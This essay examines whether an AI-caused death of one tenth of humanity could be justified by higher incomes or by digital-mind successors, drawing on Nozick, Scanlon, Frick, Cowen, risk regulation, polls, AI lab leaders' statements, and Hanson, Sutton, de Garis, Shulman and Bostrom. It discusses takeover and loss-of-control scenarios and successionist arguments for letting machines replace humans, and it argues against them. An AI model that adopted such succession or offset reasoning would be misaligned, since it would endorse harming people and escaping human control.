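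Nozick also left open whether side constraints still apply when violating them is the only way to prevent a moral catastrophe. A defender of the bargain could argue that poverty is such a catastrophe. About five million children under five die each year, many from causes that money can prevent, and these children had rights too. This is a better argument than any appeal to average incomes. But even if the survivors' new wealth immediately prevented all five million deaths a year, it would take 164 years to save 820 million children. Child deaths have also been falling for decades as ordinary economic growth has made countries richer.

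The economist Tyler Cowen makes an unusually strong case for growth but still would not accept this bargain. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that small differences in the growth rate compound into enormous differences in wealth. If the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, he writes, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. He gives people in the distant future nearly as much weight as people today, which makes lasting growth more important than almost any immediate benefit. He measures growth by "Wealth Plus", which adds goods such as leisure and a good environment to ordinary output.

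Cowen nevertheless wants societies to pursue growth only within human rights that are almost absolute. He argues that such rights can be defended because we know too little about the distant future to be confident that violating one would do more good than harm in the long run. The argument applies well to the one-in-ten case, where the 820 million deaths are certain but the tenfold incomes depend on what the machines do after killing a tenth of humanity.

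Faster growth would be a better bargain. By Cowen's arithmetic, raising growth from 2% to 3% a year would make people ten times richer than they would otherwise have been after about 236 years. Someone who values future people as highly as he does has little reason to kill 820 million people to avoid that wait. "Almost absolute" does leave room for exceptions, usually so that a government can prevent a disaster. A critic could argue that a tenfold rise in everyone's income is extreme enough to qualify, but making the survivors rich is a much weaker reason than preventing a disaster.

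### What each person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out contractualism, a theory based on justification to each person. An act is wrong, on this theory, if any set of principles that permitted it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The people applying this test all want principles that the others could also accept, so nobody can reject one merely because it is inconvenient. They compare one person's complaint with another's and do not add small complaints together into a large one.

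Scanlon illustrates this with an accident at a television station. Heavy equipment has fallen on a technician's arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, while millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what the technician is suffering.

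A victim of the one-in-ten case loses the rest of his life. A survivor's income rises from $10,000 to $100,000, and without the bargain she would have gone on living as before. His complaint against the bargain is much stronger than her complaint against refusing it, and it makes no difference that 7.38 billion people are in her position.

The same reasoning seems to forbid road traffic. Cars kill people every year, and each of those people has a stronger complaint than any commuter who would have to walk if cars were banned. Johann Frick responds in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) by looking at each person's chances beforehand. Suppose that a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine is sure to save them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors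 use the second vaccine, but it may well be the better choice for each child at the time of the injection. Frick thinks doctors are permitted to use it, because they can justify the choice to every child's parents.

This is the best philosophical defence of the bargain in the one-in-ten case with random victims. If a tenfold income is worth a 10% risk of death to each person, then nobody has a complaint beforehand, and Scanlon's test seems to allow the bargain after all.

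But people differ in how much they value money relative to safety. A woman who already has all the money she wants would take a 10% risk of death for almost no benefit. She could reasonably reject the bargain, because others would merely keep their current incomes if she refused. The children in Frick's example, by contrast, all face the same virus and have the same reason to prefer the riskier vaccine.

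Frick also limits his argument by requiring that each stage of a plan be justifiable, at the time, to the people it affects. Everyone might benefit from joining a lottery that picks people for a harmful medical experiment, since the experiment could lead to a cure. But once the lottery has picked someone, the researchers must justify strapping him to the table, and they can't do so by citing his earlier chance of escaping. If machines drew 820 million names and then killed those people, the plan would fail the same requirement. It could pass only if nobody became an identifiable victim while there was still time to save him, as with a poison that struck everywhere at once.

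### Killing, enabling and failing to prevent

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting them die. In the one-in-ten case the machines do the killing, so a developer could claim to have killed nobody. That excuse fails if a company orders its machines to kill. It is harder to judge a company that launches a system knowing that the system will kill people for its own reasons.

People are often less responsible for a harm when it results from someone else's free choice. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not guilty of a murder that the customer commits with it, though this excuse is much weaker if the shopkeeper knew about the murder in advance. The excuse may not apply at all when a machine does the harm, since machines may not be capable of bearing moral blame. In that case the developer is more like someone who opens a dam above a village and is to blame for the deaths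 in the flood.

Readers of Bostrom's paper argued about whether someone who bans the technology harms the people it might have saved from death. One wrote that if he got cancer and someone had stopped a cure from being developed, that person would have harmed him. Another answered that a patient can sue the factory whose fumes gave him cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. The first reader replied that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

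He has a point, because a ban stops willing people from helping, which goes further than withholding help. But the government's reason for stopping them also matters. A police officer may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient inside dies as a result. The officer has prevented a rescue, but he has not killed the patient in the way the driver would have killed the people in the crowd.

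Some consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think killing is no worse in itself than letting die. On their view, a defender of the bargain would have to show that higher incomes saved more than 820 million lives. If killing is even twice as bad as letting die, the number rises to 1.64 billion, about as many people as die worldwide in 26 years.

### When the poor are the victims

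Suppose the machines kill the poorest tenth of humanity, roughly the group the World Bank counts as living in extreme poverty, instead of 820 million people at random. The victims might be people who could not afford a place in a shelter, or who lived on land the machines wanted.

Measured by total income, killing the poorest tenth of people is better than killing a random tenth. Suppose the poorest tenth earn 1% of the world's income. If they are killed and the remaining 99% grows tenfold, total income rises to 9.9 times its present level. It rises to only 9 times the present level if the victims are chosen at random and earn the average income.

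Putting a monetary value on the deaths doesn't make the bargain fair. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to consumption, it is $250,000 for someone who consumes $1,000 a year, against Jones's $10 million for an American of the same age. An official who minimized the total monetary loss would let the machines kill poor people before rich ones. But these values reflect what people can afford to pay for safety, and they don't imply that a poor person loses less by dying.

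| Test | 820 million people at random | The poorest 820 million |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of every person | Fails, because some would refuse | Fails, and the victims have nothing to gain by agreeing |
| Majority vote | Could pass | Could pass on the survivors' votes alone |
| Choice behind a veil of ignorance | Depends on how cautious people are | The same, since each person still has a one-in-ten chance of being a victim |
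| Side constraints | Fails | Fails |
| Scanlon's test, by results | Fails | Fails |
| Frick's test, by chances beforehand | Could pass if everyone expects to gain and nobody can pick out the victims in time to save them | Fails, because the poor face certain death |

A majority vote protects the victims least. Nine people in ten would gain from the deaths of the poor, so even the solid majority that Häggström asks for could approve the killing. Rights that no majority can remove must therefore limit the vote. The veil of ignorance was supposed to make people impartial, but people who don't know whether they will be poor have no reason to prefer killing at random to killing the poor.

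Who the victims are also affects Bostrom's prioritarian argument for an early launch. If the poor bear the risk and others get the reward, giving extra weight to the poor becomes a reason to stop the launch.

In practice, a disaster's victims would probably not be random, because rich people can move away, store food and pay for protection. Anyone who justifies a bargain on the grounds that everyone has an equal chance should therefore explain what would keep those chances equal.

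### Against the risks that people already accept

A defender of the bargain can point out that people already trade lives for prosperity. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and no government bans cars. At that rate, a person's chance of dying on the road over a 73-year lifespan is about 1%. This shows that economic gains can justify some expected deaths, but not that a society may accept any number of them. The one-in-ten case kills as many people as almost 700 years of traffic.

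Regulators set much lower limits for risks that people do not choose. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of death as about the most that a worker should face. The limit is one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom an industry imposes the risk, and the regulator has little concern about risks below one in a million. It is also stricter about large accidents, and considers one that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The risk in the one-in-ten case is 1,000 times the public limit.

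Russell applies a still stricter standard to AI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its AI Safety Index, quotes him asking companies to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. If losing control killed everyone, that risk would mean 82 expected deaths a year. Russell says companies instead admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three. A one-in-ten risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.2% a year, or some 210,000 times his limit.

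| Feature | Road traffic | A nuclear power station | The one-in-ten case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Many small accidents | A rare accident, usually regional | 820 million deaths from one cause |
| Consent | Partial, through driving and voting | Through licensing and elections | None specified |
| Reversibility | Governments can change speeds and rules after each death | Governments can close the plant | Doubtful, above all if machines rule |
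| Compensation | Insurance pays the injured and the bereaved | Operators carry liability insurance | Nothing can reach the dead, though survivors could pay their families |
| Who profits | Most people who bear the risk | Customers and owners, with some risk to neighbours | Only the survivors, and perhaps the developers most of all |

Reversibility matters when comparing this bargain with road deaths. Societies learned to make cars safer by investigating crashes, which they could do because each crash left nearly everyone alive. A single event that kills a tenth of humanity offers no such opportunity. Road risk is also less fair than defenders of the comparison assume. A child hit by a car on the way to school never consented to the risk, and most road deaths happen in poorer countries where few people own cars. So people's tolerance of a risk is weak evidence that it is fair.

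Setting a limit per year or per flight also makes clear what the limit covers, which is easy to get wrong with AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person state a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which they would still let AI development continue. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes that AI would protect people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying this figure separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases.

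### What the public would accept

The most direct evidence is a survey of 933 Australians, reported in Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By Bostrom's simplest measure, 20 extra years would justify a 33% risk of extinction. The survey's bargain is also more attractive than a tenfold income, since it includes longer lives.

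Noetel also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that even a 50-year delay has majority support. Bostrom's simplest model instead favours launching at once. If 2.5% of people die each year, a person has about a 77% chance of reaching the longer life after a ten-year delay, compared with 95% if the launch is immediate. But Noetel's summary of the question does not mention deaths during the delay. Some respondents might have answered differently if the researchers had told them that their parents could die while waiting, and a fair test of the surgery comparison would have to include that information.

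Of the same Australians, 94% want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. Noetel calculates that experts' estimates of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher than that. He is comparing about 150 aviation deaths a year with some 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. Because the AI figure is a forecast rather than a count, the ratio is much less certain than it looks. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025, before the AI incidents and warnings of the following summer.

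In an autumn 2026 poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said that AI is developing too fast, 27% that the pace is about right and 8% that it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many want it to prioritise protecting workers. Most respondents also called economic growth highly important. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, from the same autumn, reports that 73% of Americans surveyed were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

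The polls suggest that many people care about AI's benefits and still want slower development. Vermeer leaves out this option when he argues in Scientific American that people care too much about the benefits to shut AI down, because he considers only continuing or shutting down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 50% said AI is good for them personally, but only 42% said it is good for society. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. At least some people expect to benefit from AI even though they think it is bad for society. A calculation based only on each person's own prospects would count them as supporters.

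People's fears do not always affect their political priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. They may feel powerless, or they may have given the pollster an answer they don't fully believe. Either way, we should be careful about treating anyone's answer about a 1% risk as a precise limit.

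None of these polls included the one-in-ten case, and they cover two rich countries. People living on $1,000 a year might be more willing to gamble for a higher income, but someone would have to ask them before their consent could count.

### What laboratory leaders say about going ahead

AI companies have been open about the danger. According to Noetel, AI researchers and company chief executives estimate the risk at between 2% and 25%. Cumming reports that the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until people can control it and the public supports it. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of extinction, a colleague put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The AI safety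 researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Häggström traces the habit of going ahead under uncertainty to 1945. Before the first nuclear test, physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their report, finished in 1946, found this very unlikely but called further work highly desirable. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed, and OpenAI released it anyway. In fairness, both groups thought the risk was small, which puts them in a different position from an executive who estimates it at 10% and continues.

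On 4 October 2026, Politico published an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, quotes him as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". This counts as acceptance here because he expects harm and thinks the benefits are worth it. But "some bad things" could mean lost jobs or fraud, so it would be unfair to conclude that he would accept mass death.

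The next day, New York City Council members asked AI companies why the public should accept that trade. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". In the longer version in The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, she added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. By this standard, a company could not defend the one-in-ten risk, whatever happened to incomes. It would also have to stop training any model that lacked such a case, even if a competitor continued.

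Russell thinks companies carry on because of competition. He told reporters in New Delhi that every chief executive of a leading AI company probably wants to disarm, but that none can do it alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove the chief executive. The executives' best defence is that, if a dangerous system will arrive anyway, a careful developer might reduce the risk by building it first.

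The defence does not rest on the gain being worth the deaths, so it does not support the economic bargain. Executives who use it are also committed to supporting rules that would bind them all. In early 2026, Häggström criticised Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for insisting that pushing ahead was the only way to go. By September, Amodei was calling for a deliberate worldwide slowdown to let safety research catch up. The Indian Express reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump dismissed such concerns. If an executive says that only his rivals keep him from stopping, he has much less excuse for continuing once they offer to slow down too.

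## Asking whether machine successors could make up for human deaths

In the objections based on consent, rights and fairness, machines matter as a danger to people and a source of income. But machines might also have lives that could go well or badly. Someone could then defend the one-in-ten case by pointing to the machines' lives instead of the survivors' incomes. This offset argument has four steps.

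1. Some machines would have experiences and interests.
2. There would be vastly more of these machines than there are humans, and their lives might be better.
3. Their welfare matters as much as human welfare.
4. A future with them can therefore be better than a future without them, even if many humans die along the way.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give reasons to take step 2 seriously. People can copy software as fast as they can build computers to run it. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Its designers could also leave out the boredom that cuts human pleasures short. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

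In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, a human's yearly energy could run 120 of them. If the 820 million victims in the one-in-ten case would each have lived another 40 years, they lose 32.8 billion years of life in total. The energy they no longer use could run 98.4 billion digital minds, which together would live that many years in four months.

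But this calculation gives no reason to stop at 820 million deaths. Each survivor also uses energy that could run 120 digital minds, so the same reasoning favours replacing the other 7.38 billion people, and anyone who uses it to defend the one-in-ten case is arguing for human extinction.

### Hanson and Caplan on the worth of ems

Hanson regards ems as humanity's descendants. In his Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he also writes of "our AI descendants" and compares the fear of AI to people's long-standing suspicion and hostility towards human outsiders. This view helps explain why, in his 2016 ratings, the loss of all biological humans hardly lowered the value of the em future.

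Caplan replied on Econlib that even an infinite population of ems "would not mitigate" the loss of mankind. Hanson answered in the comments that horror at this loss makes sense only to people who hold a "bizarrely numerological moral theory" in which consciousness and moral value require many atoms with exactly eight protons. Oxygen has eight protons and makes up most of the mass of a human body.

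The retort works against anyone whose only reason for denying that an em matters is that it runs on silicon. But Caplan's post didn't give that reason. He may have doubted that ems would feel anything. In an earlier Econlib post (2011), he wrote that robots without mental states would not "consume wages" any more than his toaster can "eat bread".

Or Caplan may have meant that ems' lives, however good, can't make up for human deaths. If a fire kills a woman's son, the birth of ten thousand children in another country does nothing to reduce her loss, although each birth may be a good thing. Hanson's retort doesn't apply to this reading. But Caplan goes too far if he means that infinitely many happy ems would add nothing to the value of the future, because their lives are surely worth something if they are conscious and enjoy them.

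Even Hanson does not recommend killing anyone to make room for machines. His Quillette article favours trade over conflict, and one of the dangers it discusses is a revolution in which AIs seize property and most humans die.

### What Moravec, Sutton and de Garis endorse

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects machines to take over human work. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he proposes gradually lowering the retirement age to birth, with taxes on robot-run companies supporting everyone. In his book *Robot* (1999), he describes the machines as humanity's children and urges people to bow out when they can no longer contribute. Moravec therefore endorses succession as well as predicting it, but he imagines humans retiring in comfort rather than being killed.

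Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, thinks that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no unified government that could prevent succession, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. All four are predictions, and the last is the most doubtful, since clever people often work for less clever ones.

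Sutton also approves of what he predicts. He told Patel that people should be proud of starting a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent beings design their successors instead of merely reproducing. The abstract of a talk by Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, describes AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it. This doesn't follow, since everyone's parents will inevitably die and nobody has to embrace that.

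Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship alone would not reassure him, because the Nazis were human too and he would not want to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton had already acknowledged that succession could turn out badly, although NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects an "unalloyed good".

Sutton does not endorse killing. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he wants people and machines to pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. The 820 million victims in the one-in-ten case neither volunteer nor benefit, so the bargain fails Sutton's own conditions. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports a harsher view from Google co-founder Larry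 Page, who thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win, which leaves open what happens to the losers.

Hugo de Garis, who led projects to build artificial brains in Belgium and China, predicts deaths on a far larger scale. In *The Artilect War*, he argues that humanity will split over whether to build godlike machines, which he calls "artilects". "Cosmists" want to build them, while "Terrans" oppose this because they fear that artilects would exterminate humanity. In his scenario, the Terrans must attack before the machines become too strong, the Cosmists prepare for this, and the war kills billions. But humans do the killing, mostly before any artilect exists, so this is not partial extinction by machines.

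De Garis gets "billions" by extrapolating from about one million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are a weak basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

Asked whether he is a Cosmist or a Terran, de Garis answers "I'm both". In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) writes that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than never creating artilects, because one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion humans. He adds that this sounds monstrous "and it is, in human terms". Yet he says he is raising the alarm so that people can still prevent artilects if they choose.

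He thus endorses a ranking of futures but only predicts the war. Yet he thought that work on artificial brains should continue for the time being, partly because they would create great wealth for some 30 years, and he saw no way of avoiding the war afterwards. Continuing the work for the sake of that wealth while expecting billions of deaths comes close to accepting them, even though the prospect keeps him awake at night.

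De Garis doesn't explain the figure of a trillion trillion trillion, but it matches the ratio he gives in *The Artilect War* between the raw processing speed of an asteroid-sized artilect and that of a human brain. He says the supercomputers of that time had almost reached the brain's speed but were far from intelligent. If speed determined worth, each of them would have been worth nearly as much as a person.

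### When people die but humanity continues

Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish between how bad it is for people to die and how bad it is for humanity to no longer exist. Some think only the suffering and shortened lives are bad, so there would be nothing wrong with humanity ending because everyone freely decided not to have children. Others think the absence of humanity would be a further loss, even if it came about peacefully. A few think the world would be better without humans, though most of them reject killing people to achieve that.

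In the one-in-ten case, humanity still exists, so the deaths account for almost all of what is bad about it. This weakens the offset argument, because machine successors are much better suited to making up for humanity's absence than for anyone's death.

| Loss | If everyone dies | If one person in ten dies | Could machines make up for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victims' suffering and lost years | 8.2 billion people | 820 million people | No, because the victims get nothing back |
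| Future generations | None are born | The survivors can have children | Partly, if new machine lives count like new human ones |
| Science, art and unfinished projects | Human work on them ends | The survivors can continue them | To some extent, if machines care about them |
| Memory of earlier people | No human remembers them | The survivors remember | Partly, through records and machines that value them |

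The argument that machine successors could carry on the work of civilisation has some force if every human is dead. It has less if 7.38 billion people are still alive, because the loss it addresses has mostly not happened. Permanent subjugation is a partial exception, because survivors might not be free to pursue their own projects. But the machines would have caused that loss, so they could hardly be credited with making up for it.

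Even the few who would welcome a world without humans have no reason to prefer the one-in-ten case. It involves deaths, which most of them oppose, and nearly all the human suffering and environmental damage they want to end can continue.

The word "extinction" can obscure whether humans die. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk concerns the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines. If machines killed every human and survived, intelligent life from Earth would not be extinct. Two people who agree that "we should avoid extinction" may therefore disagree about whether humans need to survive.

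### Whether the machines would experience anything

The offset argument depends on machines having experiences, and the case that they do is stronger for some machines than for others. An em, for example, copies the organisation of a human brain. A reader of the exchange between Hanson and Caplan asked what difference it would make to replace brain cells with chips that performed the same function. If the person stayed conscious throughout, a mind made entirely of chips could be conscious too. But the reader counted producing experience among those functions, and whether chips can do that is the point in dispute.

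Shulman and Bostrom's "Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination" holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This is a good principle, but it has a similar limit, since it applies only once we know that the experience is the same.

Most other AI does not copy a brain, so its resemblance to humans is less evidence that it has experiences. Hanson sees ems as far more human than other kinds of AI. He declines to speculate about when AIs might become conscious agents, because the answer would hardly affect his economic analysis. The offset argument, however, depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they feel nothing, they may make the survivors rich, but they gain nothing themselves that could be weighed against the 820 million deaths.

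A defender might reply that large numbers can make up for doubt about whether machines are conscious. If 98.4 billion digital minds have even a 1% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious minds is 984 million, more than the number of people killed. But to make up for the deaths, those minds would also need good lives. Caplan reported in 2011 that he and Hanson agreed that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist. One of his readers suggested that virtual reality would be so cheap that such a machine could spend half the day as "Emperor of the Galaxy".

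That may be so, but Shulman and Bostrom describe a bleaker possibility, in which economic pressure leads employers to delete digital minds very often and replace them with newer versions, so that enormous numbers die young. If their lives were bad enough, creating more of them would add to the harm of losing 820 million people rather than offset it. Because the human deaths are irreversible, uncertainty about what machines experience is a reason to settle that question before risking any lives.

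### Whether a new life can replace an old one

Even if the machines are conscious and happy, a defender of the offset argument must still show that creating them makes up for killing someone else. Philosophers call this the replaceability problem and have mostly discussed it in connection with farm animals. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because pigs would not exist without it. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy pig and breeds another just as happy, total happiness need not fall.

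In *Practical Ethics* (1979), the philosopher Peter Singer accepted that some animals might be replaceable in this sense, but he did not think so of beings who are aware of themselves and have desires about their own future. A man of 30 who wants to see his daughter grow up loses that future when he dies, and a new digital mind doesn't give it back to him, however happy it is. The new mind replaces him only if people matter solely for the happiness they experience.

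In another Econlib comment, a reader doubted that humans could go extinct once ems existed, because ems could assemble a human genome, make synthetic egg and sperm cells, and bring humans back whenever they liked. That might restore the species, but it would not bring back any of the people who had died.

The defender can answer that, on an impersonal view, enough good machine lives could leave the world with more welfare, even if they don't compensate the victims. But Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a person-affecting view, there is no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist.

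Person-affecting views protect humans less once the machines exist, because the machines then have interests that count too. The argument then resembles Nozick's "utility monster" case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which imagines a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster, which Nozick considered an embarrassment for the theory.

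Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but millions of extra lives are easy to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect that digital minds could have overwhelming claims through numbers alone. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they seem to confuse one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. The distinction matters to anyone who, like Scanlon, compares complaints one at a time. A single utility monster might have a stronger complaint than the man it wants to eat, but if the machines are a crowd of ordinary minds, none of them stands to gain more than he would lose.

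Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, people should give everything to super-beneficiaries once they exist, and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and warn that naively respecting the machines' interests could be disastrous for humanity, but that ignoring those interests could also be a moral catastrophe.

### Whether equal status would permit killing

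Giving machines the same moral status as humans would not entitle them to kill people. India has about 1.4 billion people and Norway fewer than six million, but Indians may not kill Norwegians for their land, however many Indians would benefit. Machines with human status would have a right to life, but the people they wanted to replace would still have one too. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton suggests that it might be fitting in some contexts to regard AIs more as citizens than as tools, but being citizens would not permit them to murder their neighbours.

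A defender could claim instead that machines would have a higher moral status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with such status a "super-patient", and cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks moral status comes in degrees and could rise above the human level. Machines might then reason about people the way people reason about pigs. Someone who thinks humans may kill pigs because humans have a higher status cannot easily dismiss this argument.

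The best reply is that any being with enough awareness of itself and its future has a full right to life, and greater abilities don't strengthen that right. We already apply this rule among humans, since a genius has no more right to kill than anyone else. Admittedly, humans would be the ones setting the threshold, and it serves their interests to set it just low enough to include themselves.

Equal status could endanger people even if machines never killed anyone. Suppose a government divides $82 trillion a year equally among 8.2 billion people, so that each receives $10,000. If a trillion digital minds then qualify, each payment falls to about $81, which might be plenty for a digital mind but would leave a human to starve. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on how fast digital minds may reproduce. They test the fairness of such limits by asking what societies would do if humans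 could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably require parents to show they could support their children, and could fairly require the same of anyone who copied digital minds.

### When machines and humans could both live

The offset argument compares a future with machines and mass death to a future with neither. It leaves out a future in which the machines exist and nobody kills anyone. If that future is possible, the value of the machines' lives doesn't justify the deaths, because the machines could exist without the deaths.

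Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: everything for humans, everything for super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans. To a total utilitarian, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective it could be at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the economy grew to 100,000 times its present size, 0.01% of it would be ten times today's entire economy, enough to give all 8.2 billion people ten times their present income.

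A strict utilitarian could still object that the last 0.01% would support more happiness if machines had it too. In an enormous economy, that share might sustain trillions of minds. But this reason for killing assumes that we must maximise total welfare, and someone can agree that machines matter without accepting that. Maximising total welfare would also endanger the machines, because it would mean deleting any digital mind whenever a slightly more efficient one could run on the same hardware.

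Someone who cares only about welfare can also avoid this result by giving extra welfare less weight the more a group already has. Suppose that machines produce 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and that we score each division of resources by adding the square root of the machines' total welfare to the square root of the humans' total welfare. The best division then gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. A defender has to explain why humans and machines should count as separate groups, but the method lets machines have nearly everything without requiring anyone's death.

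Resources could be scarcer in the early years, before the economy had grown so large, and machines and people might compete for the same land and electricity. But the people deciding whether to build the machines could avoid this conflict by building fewer or waiting longer. Delaying the creation of a digital mind would not kill it, whereas the 820 million people would die.
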